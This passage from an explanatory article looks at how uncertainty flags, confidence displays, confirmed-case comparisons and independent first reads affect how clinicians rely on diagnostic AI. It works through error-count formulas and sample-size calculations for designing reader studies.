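Any one dog has few of the 33 findings, so two readers who both report almost nothing will agree on most of them. The second row is therefore more informative. As intended, radiologists who read first were less likely to follow the AI when it marked a finding. But the AI was 94% accurate, better than either group, so following it less also meant losing some of its help.

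The first read didn't appear to slow the work. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The radiologists who read the images first often spent little time on the AI's output once it appeared. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI lower than the other group did for speeding up their work.

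Perhaps the larger drawback of having clinicians read first is that they stop using the AI as a reason to think again. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not marked, those who saw its output at once wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, while those who read first wanted one in 6%. These rates varied widely between individuals, but they fit the study by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists answered first and then resisted good advice as well as bad.

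Participants in the skin lesion experiment by Cao and colleagues also answered first, yet they switched to the AI's answer in 53% of disagreements. They had no training and presumably little faith in their own judgment, whereas the veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience. Changing an answer was also more work for the radiologists, who had just gone through a list of 33 findings. Answering first therefore probably protects trainees less than experienced clinicians from the AI's mistakes, but it also makes experienced clinicians less likely to accept a useful correction.

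### Confirmed cases for comparison

Clinicians may also check more effectively if the system gives them something to check against. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a display that adds four chest X-rays from other patients in whom physicians had confirmed the diagnosis the AI suggests. The clinician compares these with the new image, and if they don't match, the suggestion may be wrong.

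Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options. Each physician read three images without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with its diagnosis plus a saliency map highlighting the region the diagnosis was based on, and three with its diagnosis plus the confirmed cases. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on two thirds of them.

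| | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians did best with the confirmed cases, scoring five points higher than with the diagnosis alone, but that difference is small given the margin of error of about 12 points on each figure. When the AI was wrong, the confirmed cases made no difference. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with this display, but that figure covers only the images the AI got right. Across all images, the rates in the table imply about 55%, compared with 52% for the diagnosis alone.

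The researchers conclude that physicians rely on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. That would explain why its wrong answers did no measurable harm, but physicians were right on only 24% of those images without AI, so their expertise was of little use there. Seeing four clear, confirmed cases of a collapsed lung may convince a physician that the patient doesn't have one, but it doesn't show which of the other 13 options is right. Examples of the AI's second and third choices might help more, though the experiment did not include them.

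The physicians reported about the same confidence in their diagnoses with every display, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the confirmed cases did not make them noticeably more doubtful when it was wrong. Looking at four more images must also take time, but the study does not report reading times.

### Choices that can help on confident errors

A warning or a withheld answer directly affects only the cases the AI flags as uncertain. Any effect on errors the AI makes confidently would be indirect, and neither Bondi's nor Jabbour's experiment measured it separately.

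A confidence level appears on every case, but it can make confident errors more persuasive. In the skin lesion experiment, 86% of participants at first recognised one lesion as cancer, but the AI called it benign with 94% confidence before calibration. Showing them that number would have given them a reason to abandon their correct answer.

Showing the AI's confidence as a frequency may still reduce false reassurance. When participants had made the same mistake as the AI, seeing its answer without a confidence level raised their confidence in the wrong diagnosis by 13 points on a 100-point scale. With the frequency display, their confidence fell by 2.5 points. They still gave the wrong answer, but a clinician who feels less sure of a diagnosis may be more willing to order another test.

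The wording on unflagged cases may also matter. In an experiment published in 2024, people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers when the software showed a definite message only to warn of a possible cancer than when it labelled every mammogram as having cancer or not. They still relied on the software too much. This suggests leaving unflagged cases unlabelled instead of marking them "high confidence", though the messages in that experiment were about whether cancer was present, not how reliable the software's answer was.

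An independent first read is the most likely to help with confident errors, because the clinician examines every case before knowing whether the AI flagged it. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, on the findings radiologists were most likely to agree about, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 66% with a first read and 62% without one. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%.

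If those differences held for the 800 unflagged cases in the 1,000-case example, a first read would add about one right answer among the 30 confident errors and lose about 15 among the 770 correct outputs. The differences are small and uncertain, so the real result could easily be better. But if clinicians are even slightly reluctant to accept correct outputs, a first read can lose more right answers than it gains, because correct outputs far outnumber confident errors.

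To keep the benefits of showing the AI's output at once, Fogliato and colleagues suggest an added step for radiologists who disagree with it on a critical finding when its confidence is far from the threshold. These radiologists would have to write down their reasons or get a second opinion. A second opinion could preserve a correct answer that the first radiologist might otherwise abandon. But some radiologists who catch a confident error might accept the AI's answer anyway to avoid the extra work.

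## When flags help on balance and how to measure it

Flags can improve clinicians' answers on flagged cases while making them worse on unflagged ones. Researchers have to add up the errors from all four kinds of case to find out whether clinicians make fewer mistakes overall. The calculations below use hypothetical rates, because none of the studies described so far measured all the necessary rates for the same AI with and without flags.

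### The formula for final errors

A final error is a case on which the clinician's own answer is wrong after seeing the AI's output. This happens when the clinician fails to catch a wrong output or wrongly overrides a right one, so

final errors = Σ [wrong AI outputs × (1 − catch rate) + right AI outputs × wrongful override rate]

where the sum has one term for flagged cases and one for unflagged cases.

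Suppose that in the 1,000-case example, clinicians without flags catch 40% of wrong outputs and override 5% of right ones on every kind of case. With flags, they catch 60% of wrong outputs on flagged cases but only 30% on unflagged ones. They override 10% of right outputs on flagged cases and 3% on unflagged ones.

| Kind of case | Cases | Final errors without flags | Final errors with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
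| Flagged, AI wrong | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| Flagged, AI right | 130 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Unflagged, AI wrong | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Unflagged, AI right | 770 | 38.5 | 23.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 85.1 |

Flags prevent about 20 errors here. The AI alone makes 100 errors, while the clinicians make slightly more than that without flags and fewer with them.

Complacency does little harm in this example. Even if clinicians caught none of the 30 confident errors, the total would rise only to about 94, still fewer than without flags.

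Most of the benefit comes from the bottom row, where clinicians leave more right answers alone. The unflagged cases include 770 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, so lowering the override rate there by one percentage point offsets a fall of about 26 points in the catch rate. If the override rate on unflagged cases stayed at 5%, flags would prevent only four or five errors, and they would do harm overall if the catch rate on confident errors also fell below 15%.

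### The break-even point

The result also depends on how many of the AI's errors go unflagged. Suppose the AI still makes 100 errors and raises 200 flags, but its confidence scores are worse at picking out the errors, so that 60 of them are unflagged. The flags then fall on 40 wrong outputs and 160 right ones. With the same rates as before, clinicians make about 96 errors, or 114 if they catch none of the unflagged ones. Complacency then adds more errors than the flags prevent.

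With 200 flags and these rates, the formula simplifies to

final errors = 74 + *u* × (0.67 − *c*)

where *u* is the number of confident errors and *c* is the catch rate on them. Flags break even when this equals 105, the total without flags.

| Confident errors out of 100 | Final errors if clinicians catch 30% of them | Final errors if they catch none | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
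| 30 | 85 | 94 | Flags help even at 0% |
| 45 | 91 | 104 | Flags help even at 0% |
| 60 | 96 | 114 | 15% |
| 75 | 102 | 124 | 26% |

If the AI is confident in no more than 46 of the 100 errors, flags reduce the total even if clinicians catch none of those confident errors. If it is confident in more than 46, flags reduce the total only if clinicians still catch some of them.

Real systems could fall on either side of this line. Duan and colleagues tested a system that left about one in six unreliable outlines unflagged. In the colonoscopy study by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists perceived the AI's confidence as high or very high for about 65% of its wrong diagnoses. That AI had no flags, but a flag based on the same signals would probably have missed many of those errors.

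The formula can produce a small gain even when the flags are useless. If the AI placed its 200 flags at random, 80 of its errors would be unflagged, yet the final error total would be about 104, one fewer than without flags. That gain comes entirely from the assumption that clinicians override fewer right answers on unflagged cases. Researchers therefore can't judge a flag by how well it predicts the AI's errors, or by the final total alone. They need the separate rates to see where a gain came from.

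### When some errors do more harm

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless recall. Researchers can account for this by weighting each kind of error by its harm before adding the errors up.

Suppose all 30 confident errors in the original example are cancers the AI calls normal, and every other final error is a false alarm. With flags, missed cancers rise from 18 to 21, while false alarms fall from 87 to about 64. Flags are worse overall if one missed cancer is as bad as eight false alarms. If clinicians with flags catch none of the confident errors, missed cancers rise to 30, and flags are worse even if a missed cancer is only twice as bad as a false alarm.

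In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on respiratory failure, withholding unreliable scores prevented unnecessary treatments but not missed ones. The researchers note that undertreating these patients may be more harmful than overtreating them, and warn against making deferral a default safety measure. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, because it counts a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics equally.

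### A study with three arms

Measuring these rates requires clinicians to read the same cases under three conditions: without AI, with AI, and with the same AI plus flags. Comparing the last two conditions shows the effect of the flags. Comparing either of them with the first shows whether clinicians do better with AI than alone.

Most reader studies have only two arms. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such products, describes the usual comparison as reading with and without the AI. If the AI flags its own uncertainty, this design can show whether the whole product helps, but not whether the flags contribute anything.

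Existing experiments each lack a different part of the full design:

| Experiment | Conditions compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | AI, and AI with an uncertainty map | Reading without AI; answers scored as right or wrong |
| Bondi and colleagues | AI's answer shown or hidden, with or without a notice | Unflagged cases, since the AI was uncertain about every photograph; clinicians |
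| Jabbour and colleagues | No AI, all scores, and unreliable scores withheld | Doubtful scores shown with a warning |

Duan and colleagues compared results with and without the uncertainty map, which is the right way to measure the map's effect. They write that they can't separate this effect from that of the outlines without an AI-free group, but that group was needed for a different question, whether physicians were better off with the AI at all.

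In the two arms without flags, researchers should record which cases the system would have flagged, so that they can score the same confident errors in every arm. They also need to set the flag threshold beforehand using other cases, because a threshold tuned to the study's own cases would leave too few confident errors.

A study should use errors that a real AI system made. Invented errors are easier to arrange, but they may be too obvious, or wrong in ways that a real system rarely is. Real errors also tend to fall on images that people find hard, so clinicians catch fewer of them in every arm of the study. The mix of cases should also resemble ordinary work, with few diseased patients and few AI errors.

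Researchers should also time every reading. Suppose flags appear on 200 of 1,000 cases and prevent 20 errors, adding 20 seconds to each flagged case and saving three seconds on each unflagged one. Clinicians would spend about 27 more minutes in total, or 80 seconds per error prevented. A hospital could compare that with the time a second reader would need to prevent an error.

### Reading order and habits

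In a fully crossed design, every reader interprets every case in every arm, which cancels out differences in skill between readers and in difficulty between cases. In a split-plot design, each group of readers interprets only its own group of cases, so each person reads less.

When clinicians read the same case more than once, an earlier reading can influence a later one. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends presenting images and tests in random order, and notes that researchers often leave at least a month between readings of the same case. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) reviewed 34 reader studies and had some or high concern about bias in 17 of them, mainly for this reason. Only two studies seem to have randomised the order.

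Randomising the order isn't enough when testing flags, because after a month's break readers may forget the images but keep their habits. A radiologist who has learned to read unflagged cases less carefully may keep doing so in the arm without flags, where the lack of a flag means nothing. That would make the two arms look more alike than they should. To avoid this, researchers could randomly assign each reader to AI with flags or AI without them, and have everyone read without AI first. Differences between readers would no longer cancel out, so the study would need more readers.

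Habits also take time to form. In the 1,000-case example, a reader sees a confident error only once in about 33 cases, and usually doesn't find out about it. The survey by Jabbour and colleagues took about 20 minutes and included six cases with AI. That is long enough to measure participants' first reaction to a deferral message, but too short for them to learn that unflagged outputs are nearly always right. A study of complacency should run for several weeks and compare the catch rate in early and late sessions. Nobody seems to know how many sessions are enough, so the researchers would have to continue until the rate stopped changing.

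The FDA paper recommends training readers to use the AI beforehand, so that they aren't still learning it during the study. When the AI flags its uncertainty, this training should include how often flagged and unflagged outputs are wrong, because readers need these figures to decide sensibly how much to check.

### How many readings it takes

The rarest kind of case, the confident error, determines the size of the study. For two independent groups of readings, the number needed in each arm is

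*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the catch rates without and with flags, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, known as the test's power.

To detect a fall in catch rate from 40% to 30%, the formula gives 356 readings of confident errors per arm. Only 3.75% of unflagged outputs are wrong in the example, so clinicians would have to read about 9,500 unflagged cases per arm to reach that number.

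| Fall in catch rate | Readings of confident errors per arm | Unflagged readings per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 35% | 1,471 | about 39,000 |
| 40% to 30% | 356 | about 9,500 |
| 40% to 20% | 82 | about 2,200 |

A typical reader study is far too small to yield enough readings of confident errors. In the 2025 review, half the studies had five readers or fewer, and the median case set contained about 160 images. If 3% of those cases were confident errors, as in the example, five readers would produce about 24 readings of them per arm. Even *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), with 17 readers and 500 cases, would have produced only 255 such readings at that rate.

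The wrongful override rate is much easier to measure. Detecting a fall from 5% to 3% on unflagged cases takes about 1,500 readings of correct AI outputs per arm, and the AI is correct in most cases. A moderately sized study could therefore detect the benefit of clinicians relaxing their scrutiny of unflagged cases but miss the harm.

The figure of 356 assumes that every reading is independent, which is unrealistic. Twenty readers could produce 356 readings from only 18 confident errors, in a set of about 600 cases. But if one of those 18 cancers is nearly invisible, most of the 20 readers will miss it, so their readings don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. A common correction multiplies the number of readings by

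1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of readers per case and *ρ* is the correlation between their results on the same case. With 20 readers and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 2.9 times as many readings, or about 1,030 per arm. That takes 52 different confident errors and a realistic set of about 1,700 cases. Adding readers can't fully replace adding cases. With this correlation, the study would need at least 36 different confident errors however many people took part.

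This correction is too severe if the same cases appear in both arms, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. This helped considerably in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Its wrong scores came from only 23 patients, so the 95% confidence intervals for treatment accuracy were wide, at 47% to 75% without AI and 36% to 65% with wrong scores shown. The intervals overlap heavily, but the difference between the conditions was highly significant (*p* < 0.001). There was much more uncertainty about how hard such patients are in general than about whether wrong scores made them harder.

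Variation in the flag's own effect doesn't cancel out. A missing flag might be harmless on an obvious fracture and dangerous on a faint one, and some readers will relax more than others. Researchers would need a pilot study to estimate how much these effects vary before settling on a final sample size.

### Enriched case sets

Researchers can cut the number of readings by including a larger share of the rare cases. For example, they could fit 18 confident errors into a set of 120 cases instead of 600. Researchers often include extra cases with disease in a similar way. Across the studies in the 2025 review, an average of 49% of the cases had cancer.

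Enrichment alone doesn't bias the calculation of final errors, because researchers can measure the catch rate and the wrongful override rate for each kind of case in the enriched set, then apply them to the number of each kind in an ordinary clinic. Other measures carry over less directly. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), which used 129 malignant and 129 benign lesions, warns that such a design limits what researchers can conclude about predictive values, such as the share of positive results that are really cancer.

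The calculation is valid only if clinicians behave the same way in both settings, and they may not. If 96 of the 120 cases were unflagged, the 18 confident errors would make up 19% of those 96, five times the share in the original example. Readers who noticed would have good reason to keep checking, so the study could show no complacency even if flags cause it in ordinary work.

A high share of cases with disease also changes how readers behave. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers in everyday work, where about 1% of women had cancer, but 12% of the same cancers in a laboratory session where half did. In the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the original screening readers had detected 61% of the cancers, while the study's readers detected 81% without AI and raised many more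 false alarms.

Researchers disagree about whether to tell readers how common the abnormality is in the study's cases. The breast ultrasound study told them that about half the lesions were malignant, so that their decisions wouldn't be distorted by not knowing that cancers had been over-represented. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* counts it as good design for readers not to know. Telling them lets them adjust to the study's cases, but it can't make them behave as they would in a clinic where cancer is rare. For a study of flags, one compromise is to use a realistic mix of cases in the first sessions, while habits form, and add extra confident errors by the AI only near the end. The researchers would have to add them sparingly, or readers would notice and become more careful.

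The method of Evans and colleagues is a more realistic alternative. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists, all of whom had agreed to take part. Each case had a fictitious name and went to one radiologist. The system revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a test case before then.

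Hospitals that already use an AI could insert known confident errors in the same way and switch flags on at some sites and off at others. This would test complacency among clinicians with established habits and real workloads, but it would be slow. If all 50 inserted cancers had been confident errors, the practice would have supplied only 50 of the 356 readings each arm needs in nine months. Each arm would therefore need at least eight such practices to finish in that time, and probably more, because colleagues at the same hospital tend to develop similar habits.
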